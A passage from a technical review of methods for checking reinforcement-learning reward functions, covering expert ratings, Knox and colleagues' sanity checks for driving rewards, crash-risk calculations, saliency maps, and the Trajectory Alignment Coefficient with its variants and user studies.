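The closest example comes from work on language-model agents. *AdaRubric* (2026) generates a rubric, or list of scoring dimensions, for each task and uses the agent's scores as a reward. Five domain experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks, 20 from each of three benchmarks, on 1-to-5 scales for relevance to the task, orthogonality (how little the dimensions overlap) and completeness. The generated rubrics averaged 4.3, 4.2 and 4.1, compared with 3.9, 3.6 and 3.7 for human-written templates for each domain. Expert-designed rubrics scored 0.2 to 0.4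 points higher than the generated ones. A generic rubric, the same for every task, scored 1.6 for completeness.

The omissions the experts found are more informative than the averages. For some specialised tasks, the generated rubrics lacked dimensions that experts had included, such as how an agent handles a CAPTCHA or a limit on the number of requests. An agent would get no direct credit for handling these well, and a designer cannot learn what to add from a completeness score of 4.1. Raters should therefore name what is missing as well as give a score. The comparison with expert-designed rubrics would be hard to interpret if the raters knew who had written each one.

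In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rather than rated rewards, working on simplified driving tasks over four rounds. The researchers judged the rewards by counting seven kinds of violation in the resulting behaviour, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. These counts detect faults that appear in the tested situations, but they do not show whether an expert could have found those faults by reading the reward.

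### Agreement between raters

If several experts rank the same rewards, *Kendall's W* measures how well they agree. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when the rewards' ranks add up to the same total. For $m$ raters and $n$ rewards without ties,

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each reward's rank total and the average total. Suppose three experts rank four rewards from best (1) to worst (4).

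| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C | Reward D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5, so $S=3.5^2+1.5^2+0.5^2+4.5^2=35$ and $W=\frac{12\times35}{9\times60}=0.78$.

With only three raters, this apparently strong agreement is weak evidence. Three people who ranked the rewards at random would get an average W of 0.33, and they would reach 0.78 or more about 5% of the time. Much of the agreement also concerns reward D, which all three raters put last, and W falls to 0.44 without it. A study that includes one obviously broken reward should therefore also report W without that reward.

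W compares only the order in which experts rank the rewards. It therefore treats a strict expert who gives four rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 as agreeing perfectly with a lenient one who gives them 5, 4, 3 and 2, even if they disagree about whether the second reward is good enough to use. Scores on a five-point scale also produce many ties, which require a corrected formula.

Experts can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If all three judge each state by itself, as most of Booth and colleagues' participants did, they can all overlook the same error. They may also share a dislike of rewards that look odd. Experts who read carefully can still disagree, because passengers, pedestrians and car makers may want different things from the same car.

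Agreement between raters also depends on what they are asked to judge. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* had two people rate the behaviour of trained policies. Their scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the task was complete but only 0.54 on whether the behaviour looked natural. Ratings of reward code could vary in the same way, so a study should report agreement separately for each scale.

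### Eight sanity checks

An expert given a rating scale without criteria must decide what to look for. Knox and colleagues offer more structure, with eight checks for common faults in reward functions. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of these in detail, often writing to the authors for missing information. The table includes their findings where they gave a count or an example.

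| Check | Question for the reviewer | Finding in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of acting instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 shaped the reward, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Order of preference | When people agree that one trajectory is better, does it earn more? | 7 of 9 rewards paid more for a crash than for staying parked |
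| 3. Risk | How often could the car crash before staying parked earned more? | All 9 rewards tolerated far too many crashes by the standards of real roads |
| 4. Loopholes | Do trained policies misbehave in a way that earns reward? | One subtle case and no blatant ones |
| 5. Missing attributes | Does any outcome that matters have no term? | – |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome? | – |
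| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward by watching agents learn? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper give the full reward, discount factor, ending rules and step length? | Only 1 of 10 did |

Knox and colleagues regard failing any of the first four checks as a fault, and failing any of the last four as a warning.

The first check concerns shaping terms, such as a penalty for changing lanes. This penalty usually encourages steady driving, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential-based shaping would pass the check. Eight of the ten papers that the team studied in detail had shaped rewards. None of the eight explained which terms defined the task and which were there to help learning, and none discussed a guarantee like the one potential-based shaping provides.

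The driving simulator CARLA illustrates the second check. The reward in its original paper gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drive ending in a crash after 500 metres scores 501 points, while a parked car scores 0.

Redundancy is harder to see. For example, a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts collision damage to the car twice. But dropping either term would leave something out, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair costs also cover ordinary wear.

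The seventh check would flag every reward from a search like Eureka, because such searches automate trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept such tuning when the designers present the result as a training aid and state the task in a separate reward. A reviewer of a discovered reward should therefore first ask whether it is meant as a training aid or as a statement of the task.

### Working out the risk a reward accepts

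The risk check compares three trips: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway and one in which the car never moves. Let $G_{\text{succ}}$, $G_{\text{crash}}$ and $G_{\text{idle}}$ be their returns, and let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed. At the *indifference point*, driving earns the same on average as staying parked:

$$p\,G_{\text{succ}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}=G_{\text{idle}}$$

Solving for the crash rate gives

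$$1-p=\frac{G_{\text{succ}}-G_{\text{idle}}}{G_{\text{succ}}-G_{\text{crash}}}$$

In one of the papers, a car learned to cross road junctions. The reward was −0.01 per 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, and took the 20-second time limit from the paper.

| Trip | Calculation | Return |
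|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 steps × −0.01, plus 1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 steps × −0.01, minus 10 | −10.1 |
| Parked until time runs out | 100 steps × −0.01 | −1 |

The crash rate is therefore $1.8/10.9=0.165$, so $p$ is about 0.83. Under this reward, driving scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six, or once every 0.11 kilometres.

The time limit matters as well as the collision penalty, which a reader would probably look at first. If the limit were 60 seconds, as in the paper's scenarios with blocked views, and nothing else changed, the parked car would earn −3 and the acceptable crash rate would rise to 35%. A rater who sees only the reward's three terms cannot detect this effect.

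The other reward that passed the second check came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, and its indifference point is a crash rate of 3.8%, or about one crash per 26 trips of 40 metres. Knox and colleagues' paper gives a return of −515.71 for the crash, which does not lead to that rate. This figure appears to omit the effect of speed. Including speed gives about −2,342, which matches the published rate.

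LeTS-Drive's reward was the strictest of the nine by this measure, at about one crash per kilometre. That is roughly 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 in the United States. The junction reward would need a collision penalty of around 180,000, instead of 10, to set a standard even as strict as those drivers' crash rate.

Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalty low. If it were huge, an agent that cannot yet drive would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training.

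### How far the driving results go

These calculations rest on many assumptions about speeds, distances and what happens in a crash, although small changes to them would not close a 2,000-fold gap. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers trained their agents with it, so the results describe the stated task and not exactly what the agents optimised. They admit that deciding what counts as shaping is subjective. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard.

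The checks also depend on someone thinking of a revealing case. Suppose a term rewards a car for the share of the route it completes. One car always stops halfway, while another completes half of its trips and never sets off on the rest. Both average 0.5, but most passengers would prefer the second car because it never leaves them halfway. An expert who didn't think of this comparison could easily approve the term.

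*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and describes these checks as hard to do by hand. Driving is too complex for people to work through every situation in which a reward might encourage bad behaviour. The review suggests that software for generating critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automating the checks.

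Weights are also hard to judge, because the terms have different units. Few experts could say whether a metre of progress should be worth more than a degree of steering. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, for which some figures already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. An expert can dispute such a figure more easily than a weight of 0.05.

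### Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs

A reviewer cannot look for missing or redundant terms in a neural network. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried three tools that researchers had used to study other networks:

- A *gradient saliency map* shows how strongly the predicted reward responds to a tiny change in each input, such as one pixel.
- An *occlusion map* shows how much the reward changes when each region of an image is blurred.
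- A *counterfactual input* is a made-up situation that tests a guess about what the network has learned.

In the first experiment, an agent moved through a small grid to a goal in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. The team trained a network on an expert policy's moves to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move.

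To apply the true rule, the network would have to find the goal in the first image, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. But the saliency map showed that it relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, predicting 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if none was. They tested this with three made-up moves.

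| Made-up situation | True reward | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent reaches one of two goals | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Agent reaches one of many goals | 1 | Negative |

The predictions matched the guess. The network's output was close to the true reward on ordinary moves in the original grid, so testing on similar data would not have revealed the shortcut.

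However, the maps could not show whether the shortcut would harm an agent. In a new grid with goals in both corners, the network's predictions changed to about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. A policy trained on these predictions did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still had the highest predicted reward. Michaud and colleagues describe a case where the shortcut would be disastrous, in which the agent would head for an object that removed every goal when touched.

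They also studied rewards for two Atari games. In Breakout, the reward network responded mainly to the ball, as one might hope. In Seaquest, it responded mainly to the on-screen score, which changes as soon as the player scores a point. Breakout's score display changes one step too late to be useful this way.

When the team removed the score display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier. They then trained policies on the true rewards and on the learned ones, with and without the display. The returns below are measured with the true reward.

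| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Seaquest reward did better relative to the true reward after losing its main source of information than it had before. The Breakout reward focused sensibly on the ball but did no better than the Seaquest reward by this measure. The maps showed what the networks responded to but did not predict how well those networks would train a policy.

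Michaud and colleagues explain that these tools treat every change in output as equally important, whether or not it affects the best policy. They also warn that the tools can miss faults, so a clean-looking map may give engineers false confidence.

### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, dealt with one part of this problem. A learned reward may look complicated only because it contains potential-based shaping. They therefore search for the simplest equivalent reward and plot that instead. A small network $\Phi_\theta$ supplies a potential, and training adjusts it to minimise a cost such as the average size of the reward:

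$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi_\theta(s')-\Phi_\theta(s)\big|$$

This cost function favours sparse rewards, while another favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next. The method needs only the reward's outputs, so it works for any kind of reward function.

In a 10-by-10 grid with one rewarded square, Jenner and Gleave obscured the reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random. Their method recovered a reward close to the original each time. It also worked on a non-sparse reward for following a diagonal path.

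Simplification helped much less with rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences. In the grids, it made the goal somewhat easier to see for preference-based rewards, but the plots stayed noisy and hard to read. The rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true one. In mountain car, where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, the simplified plots were clearer but still noisy.

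The noise that remained in the learned rewards did not appear when Jenner and Gleave applied the method to shaped copies of mountain car's true reward. They concluded that it probably reflected real errors rather than shaping. A reviewer can't tell from the noise how much harm these errors would do. The mountain car plots also followed expert trajectories, so they would not show errors in situations that an expert avoids.

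The version that such a cost function rates as simplest is not always the one a person expects. In the earlier corridor example, the original reward was 1 for reaching the goal, and the shaped version had only small penalties for turning back. The average absolute reward over the five steps listed there is 0.2 in the original and 0.072 in the shaped version. No other potential gives a lower average, so the method would replace the familiar reward with the puzzling one. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing people several versions, each from a different cost function. They judged the clarity of the plots on their own, so a test with other readers would be a useful next step.

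Designers can also avoid networks by writing the reward function as code or, with Shi and Knox's process, as a weighted sum of named outcomes. If only a network is available, reviewers can still use the checks on preferences and risk, since these need only the returns of a few well-chosen trajectories.

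## Checking a reward against experts' rankings of behaviour

An expert who can't interpret a reward network, or who might misread a reward program, can usually still say which of two drives was better. The reward function also ranks the drives, by their returns. Comparing the two rankings tests the reward function without training a policy or needing a true reward. This test also suits people who know the task but not reinforcement learning, such as doctors or driving instructors.

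### A yes-or-no test

The simplest test looks for a single pair of behaviours that people and the reward rank in opposite orders. Knox and MacGlashan described methods for finding such misalignment in 2024, and the preference-order check that Knox and colleagues applied to papers on driving works the same way. One such pair is enough to show that the reward is misaligned, but agreement on any number of pairs can't prove alignment, because the next pair might fail.

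*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* objects that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer. Almost any reward for a realistic task will disagree with an expert somewhere, so the test rejects a reward that gets 1% of pairs wrong as well as one that gets half of them wrong. It therefore doesn't help a designer choose between the two.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The same paper introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how far the two orders agree. The procedure has four steps:

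1. Collect trajectories that show clearly different behaviour.
2. Ask an expert to rank them, or to pick the better one in each of a number of pairs.
3. Compute each trajectory's return from the reward function and the discount factor.
4. For every pair the expert compared, check whether the returns put it in the same order.

TAC is then Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

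$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only under the expert's ranking. TAC runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so a TAC of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are ranked in the same order.

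An expert can also compare gambles, such as a trip in which the car usually arrives but sometimes crashes. In the paper's example, a successful trip has a return of 10, idling has 0 and a crash has −50. The gamble succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is $0.9\times10+0.1\times(-50)=4$.

| Behaviour | Return | Reward's order | Person's order |
|---|---|---|---|
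| Success | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% success, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Idling | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

A person who would rather stay parked than take a 10% risk of crashing disagrees with the reward's ranking of one pair out of six. TAC is therefore $(5-1)/6=0.67$.

Changing the crash's return to −100 would lower the gamble's expected return to −1 and raise TAC to 1. But by the indifference-point formula, this reward would still favour driving over staying parked at any crash rate below about 9%. Exposing the fault would require adding a gamble with a much lower crash rate, such as one in 500.

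Ties matter most for sparse rewards. A reward that gives 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise ties idling with crashing and still ranks the gamble above idling, so $P=4$, $Q=1$ and $X_0=1$, and TAC is $3/\sqrt{30}=0.55$. If the reward ranked crashing above idling instead, TAC would be 0.33.

### Start states, endings and discounting

Potential-based shaping should not change the result of a good test. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that it does not change TAC in tasks that never end, provided the two sides of every comparison have the same distribution of starting states. The condition matters because shaping lowers each trajectory's return by the potential of its first state.

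Suppose one trajectory starts at X and has a return of 5, while another starts at Y and has a return of 3. Shaping with a potential of 4 at X and 0 at Y changes the returns to 1 and 3, which reverses their order. The paper proves that such a potential exists whenever the starting distributions differ.

The proofs don't fully cover the short clips that experts usually watch. When a clip stops early, after $H$ steps, the potential of its last state also remains in the return, multiplied by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma=0.99$, that factor is about 0.61 after 50 steps but below 0.01 after 500. Shaping can therefore change how short clips rank by return, even if they start in the same state. Adding a positive constant to the reward also favours the longer of two clips.

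TAC evaluates a reward function together with its discount factor. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists discounting as a source of misalignment, alongside shaping and trial-and-error design. Suppose a delivery takes 100 steps, with a reward of −0.05 at each step and an additional 10 at the last step. Its undiscounted return is 5, which is higher than the return of 0 for idling. With $\gamma=0.95$, the delivery's return is about −0.93, so idling has the higher return. An evaluator should use the discount factor the agent will train with.

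### Choosing between two rewards

The first user study tested whether TAC helps people choose between rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, a gridworld in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners watched videos of 12 trajectories and saw an expert's ranking of them. They then repeatedly chose between two reward tables under three conditions. A choice was successful if agents trained with the chosen reward learned better policies on average than agents trained with the other, with 540 agents per reward.

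| Measure | Rewards only | Rewards and TAC | Rewards, TAC and a plot of the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successful choices | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Reported workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Without TAC, 55% of the participants did no better than chance. Three others chose perfectly, so some people can choose well by reading alone. Participants tended to finish faster with TAC, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison left out the time an expert would need to produce a ranking.

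Only eleven people took part, but each worked under every condition, and the gain in successful choices was significant (p = 0.01). A bigger problem is that no expert ranked the trajectories. The researchers ranked them by the task metric, the number of steps without hunger, and used the same metric to decide which reward had trained the better policies. The study therefore shows that agreement with a metric helps to predict performance on that metric. A person's ranking would contain mistakes and might reflect other aims.

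In 11 of the 12 pairs, the two rewards also produced very different results. Agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 52 for agents trained on the better one. All 11 worse rewards seem to give a positive value to being hungry but not thirsty, a design error that Booth and colleagues had already seen among their participants. TAC might help less when both rewards work fairly well.

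### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners a harder job: tuning a reward function for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated craft should touch down between two flags. A human expert, one of the paper's authors, watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each without seeing any rewards or scores. Eleven practitioners then reviewed 15 of those pairs and tuned the function's eight weights until they were satisfied.

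After every change to the reward, all 11 people saw the return of each clip, and six of them also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

| Group | TAC of final reward | Landings on the pad | Versions tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TAC | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |
| With TAC | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| With TAC | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
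| With TAC | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| With TAC | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| With TAC | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Without TAC | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Without TAC | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Without TAC | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Without TAC | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Without TAC | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |

The average success rate was 0.63 with TAC and 0.20 without it (p = 0.042). Reported workload was 2.8 with TAC and 4.1 without.

The success result is fragile. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. If one more person in the group without TAC had produced a reward that always worked, the one-sided value would have risen to about 0.20. The two groups also had nearly the same information, because anyone could have counted the agreements from the returns on the screen. A single summary number may well make tuning easier, but the study is too small to establish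 a threefold gain in success.

In the individual results, no reward with a TAC below 0.62 got an agent onto the pad. At or above that level, TAC was a poor guide to success. A reward at 0.68 failed completely, while one at 0.62 always worked.

The reward that scored 0.73 consisted only of 1,000 points for a safe landing. Agents trained on it succeeded just 17% of the time. They may rarely have landed safely by chance, in which case the reward matches the task but is hard to learn from. Or the cause may be a fault in the reward itself, which gave just as many points for landing outside the flags.

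### Training a reward to raise TAC

Participants tried more than 40 versions on average in both groups, so Muslimani and colleagues looked for a way to automate the tuning. TAC can't guide training directly. It counts pairs, and a slight change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, scores each pair on a smooth curve:

$$\text{Soft-TAC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}y_k\tanh\Big(\alpha\big(G(\tau_k^{(1)})-G(\tau_k^{(2)})\big)\Big)$$

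Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $y_k$ is 1 if the expert prefers the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it steeper. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, each pair contributes 1 or −1, and Soft-TAC becomes TAC if the data has no ties.

Learning from preferences usually means minimising *cross-entropy*, a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model. The two methods treat mistakes very differently. The table shows how strongly one pair pushes the reward to change when $\alpha=1$.

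| Reward's verdict on the pair | Push from cross-entropy | Push from Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Right by 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Tied | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Wrong by 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Wrong by 5 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |

Soft-TAC gives the most weight to pairs that the reward scores almost equally, and almost no weight to pairs where the reward strongly contradicts the expert's ranking. This helps when the expert clicked the wrong button, but does harm when the expert was right and the reward is badly wrong, as it might be about a rare crash.

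Muslimani and colleagues prove that random labelling errors don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some candidate reward matches all the correct labels. The proof applies as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, whereas their experiments used $\alpha=1$.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's built-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
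| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 0.70 ± 0.12 | 0.50 ± 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 ± 4.4 | −30.6 ± 5.9 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 ± 41 | 991 ± 56 | 2,540 |

Soft-TAC did slightly better than cross-entropy on all three tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Both methods did much worse than the built-in rewards, although for Reacher and Hopper the built-in reward is also the measure of success.

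Soft-TAC had a clearer advantage in Gran Turismo, where training on preferences for faster laps cut the average lap from 277.7 to 270.7 seconds. Those preferences came from lap times, not people. The reward had only one adjustable weight, for progress along the track, and no single value could fit every preference pair. Under cross-entropy, the pairs it couldn't fit kept the weight down at 0.5, while Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0.

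Once a search has used TAC as its target, a high TAC on the same pairs is no longer independent evidence that the reward is good. A reward with eight adjustable weights can match any set of labels on eight pairs, even random ones, if the pairs differ in sufficiently varied ways. With 15 such pairs, it can still match about 60% of all possible labellings perfectly. Tuning by hand has the same effect, and one participant tried 89 versions while watching the score.

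An independent test needs pairs that nobody used for training or tuning. The trajectories in those pairs should also be new, because a reward trained on one pair will tend to rank other pairs containing the same trajectories correctly. A second expert's labels would also show whether the reward had fitted the first expert's quirks. Muslimani and colleagues avoided part of the problem by judging the trained rewards on task performance.

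### Detailed descriptions and language-model rewards

The September 2026 paper *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses TAC to compare learned rewards with true ones in three simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars in traffic. Each task has two versions with different true rewards, and the comparison uses 500 trajectories.

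In the paper, a language model, Gemini 3, first wrote the reward directly. Some prompts contained no description of the objective. Others contained either a realistic description, like one a careful person might write, or a "privileged" one that another model had written after reading the true reward's code.

In the paper's own method, EARS, two language models, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. EARS then generates hypothetical trajectories by picking a total for each feature, such as a number of infections and a level of restrictions. A labeller chooses between pairs of these trajectories, and EARS fits one weight per feature to the choices. In the results below, the labeller was a language model that had read the realistic description, and values are averages over three runs.

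| Objective | Written directly, no description | Written directly, realistic description | Written directly, privileged description | EARS, realistic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: limit health risks | 0.16 ± 0.20 | 0.27 ± 0.29 | 0.21 ± 0.17 | 0.85 ± 0.10 |
| Traffic: maximise average speed | 0.67 ± 0.27 | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |

For insulin, even a privileged description, based on the true code, hardly improved the reward. For average speed, a description was nearly enough to recover the true order, because the model only had to identify one quantity. In the other traffic task, the true reward trades speed against safe distances, and the privileged description produced a TAC of 0.17, compared with 0.27 for the realistic one. The model plausibly identified the right quantities but weighted them poorly. EARS replaces that weighting step with choices between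 outcomes, but on this task it did worse than direct prompting when given the realistic description.

No human experts took part, and the paper leaves open whether people could compare imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible. In a separate set of results, the labels came from the true reward. To apply that reward to imagined trajectories, the researchers fitted a translation on the same 500 trajectories they later used for evaluation, so those scores are less independent than the ones above.

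All 500 trajectories came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward, so they may include little of what an agent would do if it exploited a flaw in the candidate reward. Even the TAC of 1.00 for average speed doesn't rule out such a flaw.

### Policies that rank themselves

Ranking takes expert time, and Wang and colleagues try to get a long ranking from a few simple comparisons. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) starts from pairs in which one trajectory is better than the other. It assumes that all the better ones come from a single expert policy, which is optimal, and all the worse ones from a single weaker policy. The method then works as follows:

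1. Train a policy to imitate the worse trajectories.
2. Estimate from the better trajectories how valuable the expert would find each action in each state.
3. Shift the policy slightly towards the more valuable actions, and repeat. In theory, each new policy is better than the last.
4. Select a series of these policies, from worst to best.
5. Run every policy from the same starting states and rank the policies by their average return under the candidate reward.
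6. Compare this ranking with the known order by *Spearman's correlation*, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

The final score is the average of these correlations over the starting states. With five policies, swapping two adjacent policies in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The method trains a series of policies only once, regardless of how many rewards it is used to evaluate.

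Wang and colleagues tested it on DoorKey, a grid task in which an agent fetches a key and opens a door, and on the running robot HalfCheetah. They built rewards of known quality by taking the true reward and adding a bonus for an unrelated second goal.

| Reward | DoorKey, TAC | DoorKey, PPAC | HalfCheetah, TAC | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
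| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

Rewards with a large distracting bonus scored perfectly on TAC but lower on PPAC. Wang and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparisons are too coarse, but their pairs came from only two policies, an expert and a half-trained one, so the 50 pairs amounted to roughly one comparison repeated 50 times. Any reward that ranks the expert above the half-trained policy scores 1 on TAC. TAC could also use a full ranking, and five ranked policies would give it ten different pairs. PPAC's improvement probably comes more from the intermediate policies than from the choice of correlation.

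The method also depends on its expert and on having enough data. With little data, the estimated values of actions may be wrong, and the policies assumed to be improving may not be. If the expert isn't optimal, a reward that correctly ranks another policy above the expert's gets a lower score. Wang and colleagues add that a high score validates a reward only for behaviour that the trajectories cover.

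### Which trajectories, and how many

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends using qualitatively different trajectories and took its own from agents at early, middle and late stages of training. To find out how many trajectories are enough, the paper scored 54 rewards on small samples and checked whether those scores ranked the rewards in the same order as scores from 1,200 trajectories. It again used the task metric in place of an expert's judgement. The figures are averages of Kendall's tau over 50 samples of each size.

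| Trajectories | Possible pairs | Agreement with the full set | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

Comparing rewards on 12 trajectories gives the same order as the full set for about 91% of reward pairs, ignoring ties. That is good enough to discard poor candidates, and a person can sort 12 trajectories with about 30 comparisons. Distinguishing two similar rewards takes more trajectories. These figures come from one small gridworld, and larger tasks have more possible kinds of failure.

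The table also can't show whether some kinds of behaviour are missing, because the small samples and the full set came from the same pool. If no trajectory in that pool exploits a particular loophole, drawing more trajectories from it won't reveal it.

TAC gives every pair equal weight, so even a trajectory that shows the loophole may hardly affect the score. Suppose an expert ranks 100 trajectories and the reward puts 99 of them in the same order, but gives the highest return to the one the expert ranked last. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong, so TAC is 0.96, but a capable agent would still learn the worst behaviour in the set. An evaluator should therefore also look at the trajectories with the highest returns.

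The best way to find loopholes is to train a policy on the candidate reward, because the agent searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Adding the policy's trajectories to the ranking brings back the training that TAC was meant to avoid, but one run per finalist takes far less compute than one per candidate. Scripting bad behaviour, such as the backwards hopping that exposed flaws in HumanoidBench's rewards, takes even less.

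### Experts who contradict themselves or each other

TAC assumes that the expert's preferences are consistent. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can match all three choices, and the best possible TAC is 0.33. Asking for a full ranking prevents such cycles but hides the expert's uncertainty, which pairwise questions reveal.

Experts also make mistakes, so even a perfect reward will not score 1. Researchers can estimate its likely score by showing the expert some pairs twice. If the expert gives the same answer a fraction $a$ of the time, and mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, a perfect reward would have an average TAC of about $\sqrt{2a-1}$. For example, if the expert repeats 82% of their answers, the average would be about 0.8. In practice, mistakes are more common on close pairs, so an evaluator could report results for clear and close pairs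 separately.

Disagreement between experts is harder to handle. If two experts differ on 20% of pairs, no reward can average more than 0.8 across them, because each disputed pair counts against one of the two. A majority vote doesn't always help. Suppose one expert ranks three behaviours A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each expert's ranking is consistent.

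Muslimani and colleagues leave multiple experts to future work, and for Reacher and Hopper they trained a separate reward for each person who had rated the clips. An evaluation with several experts can report a TAC for each expert and a measure of their agreement, such as Kendall's W. An average TAC alone can hide disagreement, since 0.6 could mean that the reward agrees moderately with every expert, or that it agrees closely with most of them and contradicts one on almost every pair.

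## Judging the behaviour that a reward produces

An expert's ranking of a reward may not reflect how an agent would behave after training on it. Researchers can train a policy on the reward and ask people to judge its behaviour. People may notice a dangerous gait or an ignored instruction that the task metric does not record.

### From trained policy to human verdict

A careful study takes five steps:

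1. Train several policies on each reward, with the same learner and training budget but different random seeds.
2. Record clips of every policy from the same starting states, and pick the clips at random.
3. Tell viewers what the agent was supposed to do, but not which reward it trained on.
4. Ask viewers to rate each clip or to choose the better of two.
5. Combine the answers into a score for each reward.

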